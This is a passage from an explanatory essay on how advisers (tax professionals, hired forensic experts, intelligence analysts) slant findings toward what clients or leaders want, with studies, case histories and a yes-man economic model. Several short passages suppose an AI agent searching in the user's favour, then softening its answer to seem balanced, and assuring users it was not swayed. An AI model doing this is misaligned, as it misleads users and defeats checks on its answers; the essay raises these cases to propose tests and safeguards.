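Other evidence is more favorable to review. In *Mitigating Advocacy Bias*, an experiment with 75 tax professionals, reviewers were significantly less likely than preparers to show a bias toward the client. In *The effect of source credibility on tax professional judgment in consulting engagements*, reviewers at the largest accounting firms had access to a legal database. They reviewed most thoroughly when the firm itself had proposed the tax plan and its national office had written the memo, an arrangement that people expected to be prone to bias. The database matters because a supervisor who reads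 only the memo may never learn about a case it leaves out.

Supervisors can also influence the search before it begins. Cloyd, Spilker and Wood (2012), in *The Effects of Supervisory Advice on Tax Professionals' Information Search Behaviors*, gave 83 experienced professionals a research task and told them whether their supervisor initially believed that the law could support the client's position. They expected a more biased search when the supervisor agreed with the client, and the results generally supported this when the client had made a loss but not a gain. In both this study and Ewing and Spilker's, participants whose searches were more biased tended to give higher estimates of the client's legal support, and those who gave higher estimates tended to make stronger recommendations.

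A skeptical supervisor may therefore offset the client's influence, but not reliably. A supervisor who wants an independent view could withhold an opinion until the research is done. Giving junior staff a neutral overview of the law at the start may also help. *Effects of Experience, Task Specific Information, and Risk on Tax Professionals' Judgments* found that relevant background information significantly reduced their bias toward the client.

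### AI agents that search before they write

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine, over many steps. It often gathers its own evidence before it answers. The experiments in this section tested people, so applying their results to AI agents is an inference, but a biased search could also lead an agent to give biased advice.

Suppose a user writes, "I'm hoping I can deduct the losses from my music business. Can I?" An agent might search for "music business losses deductible" instead of something neutral like "music business or hobby court decisions". It could then summarize and weigh every result fairly and accurately, and still give the user too much hope. Someone who checked the answer against its cited sources would find nothing wrong.

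Testers could look for this by giving an agent the same question twice, with the user leaning opposite ways, and comparing its search terms, the documents it opens, and its answers. The answers alone could be misleading, because an agent that searched in the user's favor and then softened its conclusion to seem balanced might give the same answer both times, based on different evidence.

For the same reason, telling an agent to be more critical when it writes its answer may not work. Like the ten-point discount, the instruction could make a well-researched answer too negative while leaving a badly researched one too positive. It might be better to have a separate copy of the model plan the search from the facts and the legal question, without seeing which answer the user wants. Developers could also have another model review the draft, but that model should be able to run its own searches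 for cases the first one missed.

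## Forensic experts engaged by one side of a court case

A lawyer who hires a psychologist to assess an offender usually wants a particular answer, and the psychologist knows it. But the psychologist's task is to help a judge or jury. Short (2024) points out in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* that Ontario's rules require experts to give fair and non-partisan evidence whichever side hires them.

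A lawyer's wish for a particular finding, like a tax client's wish to pay less, is almost worthless as evidence of what is true. So if an expert's findings depend on which side hired them, the evidence can justify hardly any of the difference.

### What trial records could not settle

Much of the research concerns American laws that allow a state to confine sex offenders in mental hospitals after their prison sentences end, if experts consider them likely to reoffend. Experts for both sides often use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which rates psychopathic traits on a 40-point scale. A score of 30 is the conventional threshold for psychopathy.

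In 2008 Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues compared PCL-R scores from 23 Texas trials. The prosecution experts' scores averaged about 24 and the defense experts' scores about 18 for the same people, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*.

That gap could appear even if no expert changed a score to suit a client. Suppose nine experts would honestly give an offender nine different scores, from 18 to 26. If the prosecution hires from the three highest scorers and the defense from the three lowest, their experts will average 25 and 19. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) calls this a selection effect. An allegiance effect occurs only if experts shift their scores toward a side after it hires them.

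Random assignment can separate the effect of selection from the effect of working for one side. If chance decides who works for which side, experts who tend to score high should be about equally common on both, so selection can't explain a consistent gap between the two sides' scores.

### The same files for both sides

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The researchers offered experts two days of free training on the PCL-R and the Static-99R, which estimates the risk of sexual reoffending. In return, the experts agreed to come back and score offenders' files as paid consultants. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 experts signed up and 108 returned three weeks later.

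Each expert then spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defense. The lawyer's remarks were only mildly partisan. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives the example of a defense lawyer saying that not every sex offender is at high risk of reoffending. The lawyer also hinted at more paid work. The experts received $400 and scored up to four files. Everyone got the same files, which contained real court and prison records and a made-up interview transcript. Only four experts guessed that the consultation was fake.

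In the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R than experts who thought they were working for the defense. The researchers had picked the fourth offender for his very low level of psychopathy, which left defense experts less room to score him lower.

Researchers often describe such a gap with d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within each group. According to Short, the significant differences on the PCL-R ranged from d = 0.55 to d = 0.85. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

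The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts, as if each pair had met in court. The prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in that direction in fewer than 3% of pairs.

This is close to a direct test of independence, because the evidence stayed the same while the preferred answer was reversed. But it had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defense's too low, or both. Murrie notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed bias. The effect could be larger in real cases, where experts spend much more time with the lawyers and may receive different information from each side. But the prospect of cross-examination might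 restrain the experts.

### Why the looser instrument moved more

On the Static-99R, the differences ranged from d = 0.14 to d = 0.42 and were not statistically significant. Its items are mostly facts in the offender's record, such as age and earlier convictions, on which experts should agree. The PCL-R also requires judgments about personality, such as whether someone is glib or lacks remorse, and two experts can honestly disagree about these after reading the same interview. Similarly, knowing the contract price barely changed how the home appraisers described a house but strongly affected how they weighted the comparables.

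In an experiment by McAuliff and Arter (2016), which Short summarizes, experts on child witnesses read a police interview with an alleged victim. Those hired by the prosecution made a larger share of comments that favored the prosecution (d = 0.84). This allegiance effect was clearest when the interview was not blatantly flawed, which suggests that bias has more effect when the evidence is ambiguous.

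Strict scoring rules may just shift the bias to a later step. To turn a Static-99R score into a risk of reoffending, the expert has to choose a comparison group and a time period. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a study in which defense evaluators tended to prefer five-year rates among routine offenders, while prosecution evaluators tended to prefer ten-year rates among high-risk offenders. Two experts could therefore agree on the score and still tell the court very different true things. The study grouped evaluators by the side that usually hired them, so some of the difference may come from which experts each side chooses.

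### Experts who choose their side

Random assignment removed selection from the 2013 experiment, but selection still operates in real courts. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would choose to work for the prosecution, the defense or the court in a death-penalty case. Most (68%) would work for any of the three, 20% would refuse all three, and 2% would work only for the court. Another 9% would work for the defense, or for the defense and the court, but not for the prosecution. None would work only for the prosecution.

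The psychologists' choices were related to their views on the death penalty. On a nine-point scale of support, those who would work for anyone averaged 3.3, and those who would reject only the prosecution averaged 2.0. Those who refused all such work averaged 2.7, which was lower than the average for those who accepted some. The experts available for these cases may therefore be less opposed to the death penalty than their profession as a whole.

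Only 18 people rejected just the prosecution, and Neal asked what they would do rather than observing what they did. The survey also can't show that their opinions affected their findings. But selection can mislead a court even when every expert is independent, because lawyers may consult several experts and call only the one whose findings help. Someone using an AI assistant can do much the same by asking a question several times and keeping the answer they like.

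### Experts who think the problem is other experts

After the 2013 experiment, the researchers sent the participants their scores for comparison and surveyed them twice. According to the project report, reproduced by Grantome, all agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, yet most considered themselves relatively free of it. They tended to suspect it in colleagues unlike themselves. Public-sector experts thought private practitioners were the most vulnerable, and older experts thought younger ones were.

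Neal cites research in which psychologists who were more fully socialized into the profession believed more strongly in their own ability to be objective.

An expert's assurance of objectivity is weak evidence, even if it is sincere, because experts who have been swayed will probably give the same assurance as those who haven't. The same caution applies when an AI assistant tells a user that it has not been swayed by the answer they hoped for.

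Records are more useful. Palo Alto University suggests that evaluators keep a database of their scores and compare their averages when working for the prosecution and for the defense. A gap would be a reason to look more closely, though it wouldn't prove bias, since the two sides may send evaluators different kinds of offenders.

### Telling experts to consider both sides

The best remedy depends partly on the cause. *Adversarial allegiance* (2015), a summary of Murrie and Boccaccini's research review, lists loyalty to the team, a tendency to favor confirming evidence, and money as possible explanations. Murrie and Boccaccini think any of these could matter, depending on the expert and the situation. Most remedies researchers have tested address how experts handle evidence, and would do little about an expert who knowingly slants a report to get more work.

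In *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations is not Eliminated by Two-Sided Instructions*, Sauerland, Otgaar and colleagues (2020) had students play expert witnesses in a case of alleged child sexual abuse. A letter from the side that had hired them emphasized the parts of the file that helped its case. In all three experiments, with 143, 139 and 123 students, those hired by the defense found the allegations less reliable. The simplest remedy, asking students to consider the opposite conclusion by looking for points on both sides, did not eliminate the effect, and neither did giving them three possible scenarios. Because the letters contained arguments, the effect may be partly ordinary persuasion rather than loyalty to a client.

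The students in those experiments got the instructions after reading the file, when they might already have made up their minds. *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements* (Arbiyah, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested giving students two scenarios beforehand, one in which the abuse had happened and one in which someone's suggestions had led the child to believe it had. The scenarios made no significant difference in an experiment with 150 students. A second experiment with 205 students added letters from the two sides, but the letters produced no allegiance effect, so there was no bias for the scenarios to reduce. The experiments were online, 47% of participants dropped out, and many couldn't correctly say who had hired them.

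When Arbiyah and colleagues combined the two experiments, students who considered the scenarios rated the suspect's guilt at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 45 for the others. This was a very small effect on one of several questions. Even a large drop would not have shown that the method reduces allegiance, because the method could make experts on both sides equally more skeptical and leave the gap between their ratings unchanged.

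Arbiyah and colleagues also describe three studies in which similar methods did help. In one, by Rassin, reading about another suspect had no significant effect, but people saw the case against the main suspect as weaker after working through on paper how the evidence fitted the alternative. These studies tested attachment to a favored explanation, which is a different problem from working for a client who wants a particular explanation.

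Reminding experts of their duty hasn't clearly worked either. Short gave participants material from the defense and also told some of them about an expert witness's duties. The reminder did not reduce the bias, but the experiment had only 38 participants and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richard Heuer developed a more structured method for intelligence analysts, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Otzipka and Volbert (2026) describe its eight steps in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*.

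Suppose the furniture company launches in Canada, sales are poor, and the manager blames the weather. An analyst using ACH first lists the possible explanations, then the evidence, including any expected evidence that is missing. The analyst then rates each piece of evidence against each explanation as consistent (+), inconsistent (−) or neutral (0).

| Evidence | Bad weather | High prices | Late deliveries |
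|---|---|---|---|
| Sales missed the forecast | + | + | + |
| The spring was cold and wet | + | 0 | 0 |
| Sales were lowest in the wettest weeks | + | 0 | 0 |
| Rival brands sold more than usual | − | + | + |
| Few customers complained about delivery | 0 | 0 | − |

In the fourth step, the analyst removes evidence that can't distinguish between the explanations, such as the first row, and reconsiders the list of explanations. In the fifth, the analyst compares the columns and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it. Here the analyst favors high prices because it has no minuses, even though bad weather has the most pluses.

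The sixth step is to check whether this conclusion depends on a few items, such as the rivals' sales, that might be wrong or open to another reading. The analyst then reports how likely each explanation is, and finally names future developments that would cast doubt on the conclusion, such as sales staying low after a price cut.

ACH makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the analyst still has to choose the ratings. An analyst who wants to agree with the manager could decide the rival brands serve different customers and change the minus to a zero. Bad weather would then have no minuses and more pluses than high prices. The two rows about rain may also count the same fact twice. Otzipka and Volbert cite critics who raise similar concerns about subjective ratings and how analysts divide up the evidence.

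### Testing the method on hired experts

Otzipka and Volbert tested ACH on 159 people, mainly psychologists and psychology students, who knew how to assess witness statements. Participants first heard from whoever had hired them (the defense, a lawyer for the alleged victim, or the court), then read an ambiguous file about alleged child sexual abuse. About half then used steps two to five of ACH. The others followed the usual German approach, which requires experts to try to rule out alternative explanations before they accept a statement. The experiment therefore compared ACH with a looser version of the same idea, rather than with unaided judgment.

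Participants rated the credibility of the allegations from 0 to 100. With the usual approach, those hired by the victim's lawyer gave an average rating of 28, those hired by the court 24, and those hired by the defense 22. With ACH, the averages were 27, 32 and 19, in the same order. Neither the hiring party nor the method made a statistically significant difference.

The participants also named the evidence they found most compelling. Otzipka and Volbert scored these choices from −1 (all favoring the defense) to +1 (all favoring the alleged victim). Here the hiring party did make a significant difference. With the usual approach, the average was −0.80 for those hired by the defense and −0.66 for those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer. With ACH, the averages were −0.94 and −0.71, so the gap was no smaller. Of the 31 people who used ACH for the defense, 26 chose only evidence that favored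 the defense.

The estimated effect of the hiring party on which evidence people emphasized was almost the same size as its effect on their credibility ratings. The p-value, which is the probability of differences at least this large if the hiring party had no effect, was 0.047 for the evidence and 0.060 for the ratings. These fall just on either side of the conventional cutoff of 0.05, so they don't support the claim that the hiring party affected which evidence people emphasized but not what they concluded.

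The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from ACH. Otzipka and Volbert planned for 206 participants but couldn't find enough people with the necessary knowledge. Those who took part had no previous training in ACH, and only some had served as expert witnesses in court.

Some earlier tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) found that it reduced confirmation bias among laypeople, but several found no such benefit, particularly among experienced participants. In an experiment by Maegherman and colleagues on a murder case, students who used ACH judged the evidence and the suspect's guilt much as other students did, but neither group showed the expected bias, so ACH had none to reduce.

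In all the experiments that tried to create allegiance, participants learned who had hired them before they assessed the evidence. Palo Alto University still recommends considering the opposite, but also suggests that evaluators do their initial scoring without knowing which side made the referral, where possible. Some Australian courts use "hot tubbing", in which the opposing experts meet outside court to work through their differences. Two experts who scored the same offender 18 and 24 could go through the checklist together and find the items they disagreed on.

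## Intelligence analysts whose leaders have already decided

Intelligence analysts study intercepted messages, satellite images and informants' reports, and tell political leaders what this evidence probably means. Like forensic experts, they often know which conclusion would be welcome. But they have no opposing side to work for, and the leaders who want that conclusion also have power over their careers. Sometimes those leaders announce the conclusion publicly before the analysts finish.

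A leader's belief about a foreign country is usually weak evidence, because much of it came from intelligence reports. But leaders sometimes learn things firsthand, such as from a call with another head of government, so an analyst should ask what they heard.

### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration was arguing for action against Iraq. Before the intelligence agencies had finished their joint estimate of Iraq's weapons, Vice President Dick Cheney declared that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* points out that Congress, not the White House, had requested the estimate.

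The agencies completed the estimate in October. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, although the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear program. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the estimate's conclusions were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports, according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004).

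Some of the failure was ordinary bad reasoning. The Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report* summarizes the account of Walter Slocombe, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the intelligence. Analysts expected Iraq to be hiding weapons because it had hidden them before, and they did not ask what the evidence would look like if Iraq had none. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses is meant to make analysts ask that question.

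When analysts assume that a country is hiding evidence, their beliefs about it can be very hard to correct. Suppose they start out 90% sure that the country has weapons, and four independent searches find nothing. If each search had a 50% chance of missing real weapons, the probability should fall to 36%. If the analysts assume that the country hides weapons so well that each search had a 90% chance of missing them, the probability falls only to 86%.

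### Direct pressure or a climate of expectation

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence of officials trying to pressure analysts into changing their judgments. In a separate conclusion, it also cleared Cheney's visits to the CIA, according to OnTheIssues' excerpts from the report. But Democrats on the committee saw ample evidence of intimidation, while Republicans stressed that no analyst had reported being pressured, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. Some analysts had told the committee that they felt a need to emphasize one piece of evidence over another. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Committee to release critical Iraq investigation* reported that Democrats counted this as a form of pressure.

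The presidential commission reached a similar verdict in 2005. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* quotes its finding that the analysts all denied skewing any judgment because of politics. But the commission added that they worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom."

Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official under George W. Bush, defends the administration in *War and Decision*. He writes that earlier administrations, foreign intelligence services and UN inspectors had made similar assessments. If so, the belief that Iraq had weapons can't have originated in the Bush administration's wishes.

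They could still have made analysts more certain of it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compares the October estimate with earlier ones and argues that the shift suggests, but does not prove, undue influence from policymakers. Jessica Mathews, who led Carnegie, was blunter in its response to the Senate report (2004). She asked what else could explain a set of changes that all made the threat sound graver, while top officials were demanding raw intelligence and the Pentagon had set up its own intelligence cell.

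The analysts' denials are not conclusive, since forensic experts who took part in the allegiance experiment also mostly considered themselves free of bias. Slate's *The Big Idea* objects that the commission counted almost nothing except blunt demands as political pressure and attributed the rest to tunnel vision.

The administration also wanted the agencies to find a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and Slocombe credits them with resisting that pressure. This is the strongest evidence that analysts didn't simply write whatever the White House wanted. They may have been easier to sway on weapons because they already believed Iraq had them and the evidence was ambiguous. A climate of expectation fits the record better than direct orders do, but nobody can say how much of the error it caused without rerunning 2002 with a White House that hoped to hear that Iraq had disarmed.

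Some of the discouragement came from inside the CIA. An agency that has committed itself to a conclusion can come to prefer that answer, whatever its leaders want. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlighted a passage in the commission's report about two analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves". They had questioned the reliability of "Curveball", an Iraqi defector whose story of mobile biological weapons laboratories turned out to be invented.

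### Venezuela and Tren de Aragua

In early 2025 the Trump administration wanted to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. That law applies to citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. The policy therefore depended on whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang.

Stephen Miller, a senior White House aide, asked for an assessment in January. Julia Curlee, then on the White House's National Security Council staff, passed the request to the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who write joint assessments for all the agencies. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) recalls that Miller's question matched the act's legal test almost word for word. The question was proper, but anyone who knew the law could see which answer would help.

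The council reported in late February that the government was probably not directing the gang. Trump invoked the act on March 15 anyway, and the New York Times revealed the contradiction five days later. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* uses press reports to trace what happened next. On March 24, Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the council's chairman to "rethink" the assessment by the end of the week. On April 3, according to Savage, Barnes and Haberman of the New York Times, Kent wrote to intelligence officials that the assessment needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president.

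The council kept its conclusion in a second memo on April 7, judging that the government of Nicolás Maduro "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States, the Miami Herald reported. The evidence was mixed. The National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025) describes how in 2023 the government cleared the gang out of the prison it used as a base, although the gang's leaders escaped, possibly with help from low-level officials. Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, and his colleagues used the second memo to explain how most agencies had reached their view and why the FBI partly disagreed, according to The Spokesman-Review.

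FBI analysts believed that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate and using them as proxies. They relied partly on interviews with detained migrants, who the other agencies thought had reasons to lie. The FBI's view was more useful to the White House, but that alone doesn't make it sycophantic. CSIS suggests it may reflect agencies' ordinary tendency to overvalue the intelligence they collect themselves. The FBI had also set out its case in a January memo, described in the Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S., FBI warned*.

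Leaders can legitimately ask analysts to look again. CSIS notes that more than a month had passed and that Kent may have wanted the council to consider new interviews. If so, he was offering evidence. But according to the reported emails, Kent also argued in March that sending gang members to the United States was a hostile act even if Venezuela's government wasn't directing them. That argument is about policy and has no bearing on whether the government was directing them. The concern in April about how others might use the document was simply pressure. Gabbard's office called the Times's account of the emails "false and fabricated".

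### The removal of the council's leaders

In May 2025, a week after her office released the second memo, Gabbard removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Each had served for more than 25 years. Her office told AP that she had fired them because they opposed Trump, but gave no examples. The Independent's *Gabbard fires top officials for alleged leaking* gave leaks to the press as a second reason and reported that her staff denied the memo's conclusion had played a role. Gabbard's office also accused the two of politicizing intelligence themselves. The top Democrat on the House intelligence committee asked her for proof of bias, Landay and Banco reported.

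The administration's broader complaint is that career analysts slant their work against Trump, which would be contrarianism. Analysts who dislike a president might do this. Curlee, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that a CIA review found real problems in a 2016 assessment of Russian election interference, including a rushed timetable and the use of a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. She also notes that the Senate Intelligence Committee had upheld the assessment. But the administration has offered little evidence of contrarianism in the Venezuela case, and the council gave detailed reasons for its answer.

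Whatever the motive for the dismissals, analysts elsewhere could take them as a warning, because two colleagues had lost their jobs after delivering an unwelcome finding. Officials quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2025) said Gabbard had also added layers of approval for joint reports, which slowed publication and deepened fears of political influence.

The council has since shrunk. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in national security, took over temporarily. By July about 20 of the council's staff had left or lost their posts, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). The Senate then confirmed Jay Clayton, a former prosecutor, as director. *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*, by Lillis,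 Holmes and colleagues, quotes an official who calls the council "severely understaffed". It also reports wide agreement in both parties that the director's office had grown too large, and many of those removed went back to their home agencies.

The CIA stopped co-writing the council's assessments in 2025. Banco and Landay (2026) report in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that it has resumed work on some of them in recent months. In August, a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge to the deportations without deciding whether Trump had used the act properly (ABC News, *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act*, 2026).

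### Intelligence Community Directive 203

American analysts had written rules against all this. Congress responded to the September 11 attacks and the Iraq failure with a 2004 law that makes the director assign someone to ensure that finished intelligence is objective and independent of political considerations. Intelligence Community Directive 203 turns the law into working standards. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.)

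The directive requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and to consider contrary information. They must not let a preference for a policy influence their judgments, or shape an assessment to suit a particular audience. They must also express likelihood in standard terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
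| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the council's "probably" meant there was still a 20% to 45% chance that Venezuela's government did have a policy of cooperating with the gang. If the furniture company's Canadian launch had a 40% chance of success, it would be "unlikely" to succeed, and at 52% it would have a "roughly even chance". An assistant that used these terms could not describe a 60% chance of failure as "some execution risk".

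Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgment is. An analyst can have high confidence in a 50% estimate that a fair coin will land heads, but low confidence in a 50% estimate about a secretive government's next move. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers might confuse them.

Analysts must also assess plausible alternatives, explain any change from earlier judgments, and name developments that would alter their view. The Venezuela memo named some, such as transfers of weapons to the gang. The directive says that readers should hear about significant disagreements between agencies. This would not have fixed everything in 2002. The agencies did record dissents then, but Curlee points out that these stayed classified while the disputed claims reached the public.

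An analytic ombudsman hears complaints of bias or politicization. The ombudsman can advise analysts confidentially, arbitrate disputes and start inquiries. Analysts outside the director's office must normally try their own agency's procedures first, but can skip this step if they doubt it would protect their confidentiality.

Barry Zulauf, who wrote *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, was the ombudsman when Congress asked about intelligence on the 2020 election. In a January 2021 report to the Senate, he reported complaints from analysts working on Russia that managers were holding back or softening findings the administration would dislike. He also found that some analysts working on China were reluctant to put their findings forward because they disagreed with the administration's China policies and did not want to support them. The managers were being sycophantic, but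 the China analysts were being contrarian, a problem that an ombudsman looking only for flattery would have missed.

The ombudsman can't protect analysts from pressure at the top of the organization, however. The directive describes the post as independent, but the ombudsman reports to a deputy of the director who may be applying the pressure. Curlee wants Congress to give the ombudsman direct access to its oversight committees and require notice before an ombudsman is removed. She also wants written reasons whenever a director withdraws or substantially revises an assessment. In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, Curlee and Feinberg (2026) think the directive improved analysis only modestly, mainly by making different agencies' work easier to compare.

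### Giving someone the job of disagreeing

Israel tried a different remedy after Egypt and Syria caught it by surprise in October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had clung to the idea that Egypt would not attack until it had better long-range weapons, and had explained away the signs of war. It later set up a small devil's advocate office, whose staff argue against the prevailing assessment.

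Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, describes the office in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers whom other analysts respect write its papers on unlikely but dangerous changes. Their memos go to the head of military intelligence and the main decision makers, so the managers they criticize can't suppress them. But an official dissenter can't make leaders believe an argument, and the office still existed when Hamas surprised Israel again in October 2023.

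A red team attacks a plan or assessment from an opponent's or skeptic's point of view. The CIA created one, the Red Cell, just after the September 11 attacks. But a red team can also support the answer a leader already prefers if its members are chosen for their views. In 1976 the CIA let Team B, a panel of outside experts picked for their darker view of the Soviet Union, write a rival assessment of Soviet military aims. The panel found no evidence of one kind of Soviet anti-submarine system, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed it undetected. Many of its alarming estimates proved too high.

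Some experimental evidence supports assigning a critic. In Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations on business problems than groups that sought consensus. But Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, suspected that someone playing the role of critic was less effective than someone who really disagreed.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared people who really held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either did not know the advocate's own view, knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, or knew that the advocate believed the assigned position. The real dissenters led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the advocates did. Even the advocate who believed the position did worse, which suggests that being assigned the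 role weakened the effect. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

People may dismiss an assigned critic as just doing a job, and feel they have considered the other side once they have heard the objections. But these experiments measured how people thought and the quality of their proposals, not whether they judged uncertain facts more accurately. The experiments also compared assigned dissent with real dissent, which an organization can't always count on having.

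Another limit of role-played disagreement is that a devil's advocate objects whether the assessment is right or wrong. The objection alone therefore isn't evidence of a mistake, just as the manager's support means nothing if she endorses every plan. Only the advocate's arguments can be informative. The State Department bureau's dissent on Iraq was different, because the bureau accepted other parts of the estimate and objected where it thought the evidence was weak.

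The same applies when a user asks an AI assistant to play devil's advocate. The assistant will usually find some objections to any plan. The user can check whether the objections are sound, but shouldn't take their number or force as the assistant's verdict on the plan. To get the verdict, the user has to ask separately how likely the plan is to fail.

### How close analysts should get

One way to protect analysts from a leader's wishes is to keep them away from the leader. Sherman Kent, who founded modern American intelligence analysis, thought analysts needed that distance to stay objective. But Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, worried that leaders would ignore analysis detached from the decisions they faced.

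Directive 203 is meant to satisfy both concerns. It requires analysts to be independent of policy preferences, but also to follow their readers' schedules and priorities and address the implications of what they find. Curlee cites the scholar Mark Lowenthal, who compares the boundary between leaders and analysts to a semipermeable membrane that lets questions and information through. Politicization occurs when a leader crosses that boundary to change the answer, or when an analyst crosses it to promote a policy.

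This division is sensible but hard to keep in practice. Analysts may answer the wrong question if they don't know what the leader is deciding, but knowing it often lets them guess the answer the leader wants, as with Miller's question about Venezuela. An intermediary could remove the leader's opinion from a request before the analysts see it, but couldn't hide what was at stake without making the request less clear. The analysts might also have read the leader's opinion in the news.

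Access to leaders doesn't guarantee influence either. According to the Arms Control Association, Carl Ford, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, told the presidential commission that he had raised his analysts' doubts about Iraq's nuclear program with senior officials before the invasion.

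## An economic model of yes-men and of contrarians

Appraisers, tax advisers, expert witnesses and intelligence analysts all depend on people who can give them more work or take it away. Economists have built simple mathematical models to find out when that dependence makes advisers agree or disagree too much.

### Pay for good work becomes pay for agreement

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) considers a firm that wants a worker to research a question carefully. Research takes effort, so the firm ties pay to the quality of the report. If the supervisor has no other way to check the report, she can only compare it with her own view. A careful report should usually be close to her view, since both are estimates of the same truth, so agreement is a reasonable sign of careful work. But a worker who has some idea of her view can increase the agreement by moving the report toward it.

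The supervisor may sincerely want the truth and still get this result. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), a paper on how organizations lose information, interprets Prendergast's work as showing that incentives produce the yes-man, not a "character flaw". The report is still sycophantic, but hiring more honest people may not fix it.

### A worked version

Suppose the manager of the garden furniture company asks her analyst to forecast the profit from the Canadian launch. Such launches break even on average, with a standard deviation of $100,000, so the profit has a variance of 1 in units of $100,000. The analyst's research gives an estimate of the profit with an error of variance 1, and the manager's experience gives her a separate estimate with the same error variance. The analyst also overhears a remark that hints at the manager's estimate, with a further error of variance 1.

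An honest forecast weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. The record of past launches and the research each have a precision of 1. The hint has a precision of 0.5, because it contains the manager's error as well as its own. The total is 2.5, so the research gets a weight of 1/2.5, or 0.4, and the hint gets 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. The remaining 0.4 goes to the break-even average of past launches.

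If the analyst's pay falls with the squared gap between his forecast and the manager's reading, he has to predict her reading instead. His best guess from his research alone is half the research reading, with an error variance of 1.5. The hint is a better guide, with an error variance of 1, so it gets a weight of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, and the guess gets 0.4. Since the guess is half the research reading, the research ends up with a weight of 0.2.

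Best estimate of the truth = 0.4 × research + 0.2 × hint

Best match to the manager = 0.2 × research + 0.6 × hint

Suppose the research points to a loss of $100,000 and the hint to a profit of $100,000. The honest forecast is a loss of $20,000, but the forecast that pays best is a profit of $40,000. The best-paying forecast gives the hint a weight of 0.6, of which 0.2 is warranted updating and 0.4 is sycophancy. Botas and colleagues call sycophancy about factual claims pandering.

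Without the hint, the analyst faces no conflict, because half his research reading is both the best estimate of the truth and the best guess at the manager's view. If he knows her view exactly, he repeats it, and his report reflects none of his own research.

The next table shows how uncertain the manager remains after she combines the report with her own reading, if she knows which weights the analyst used and corrects for them.

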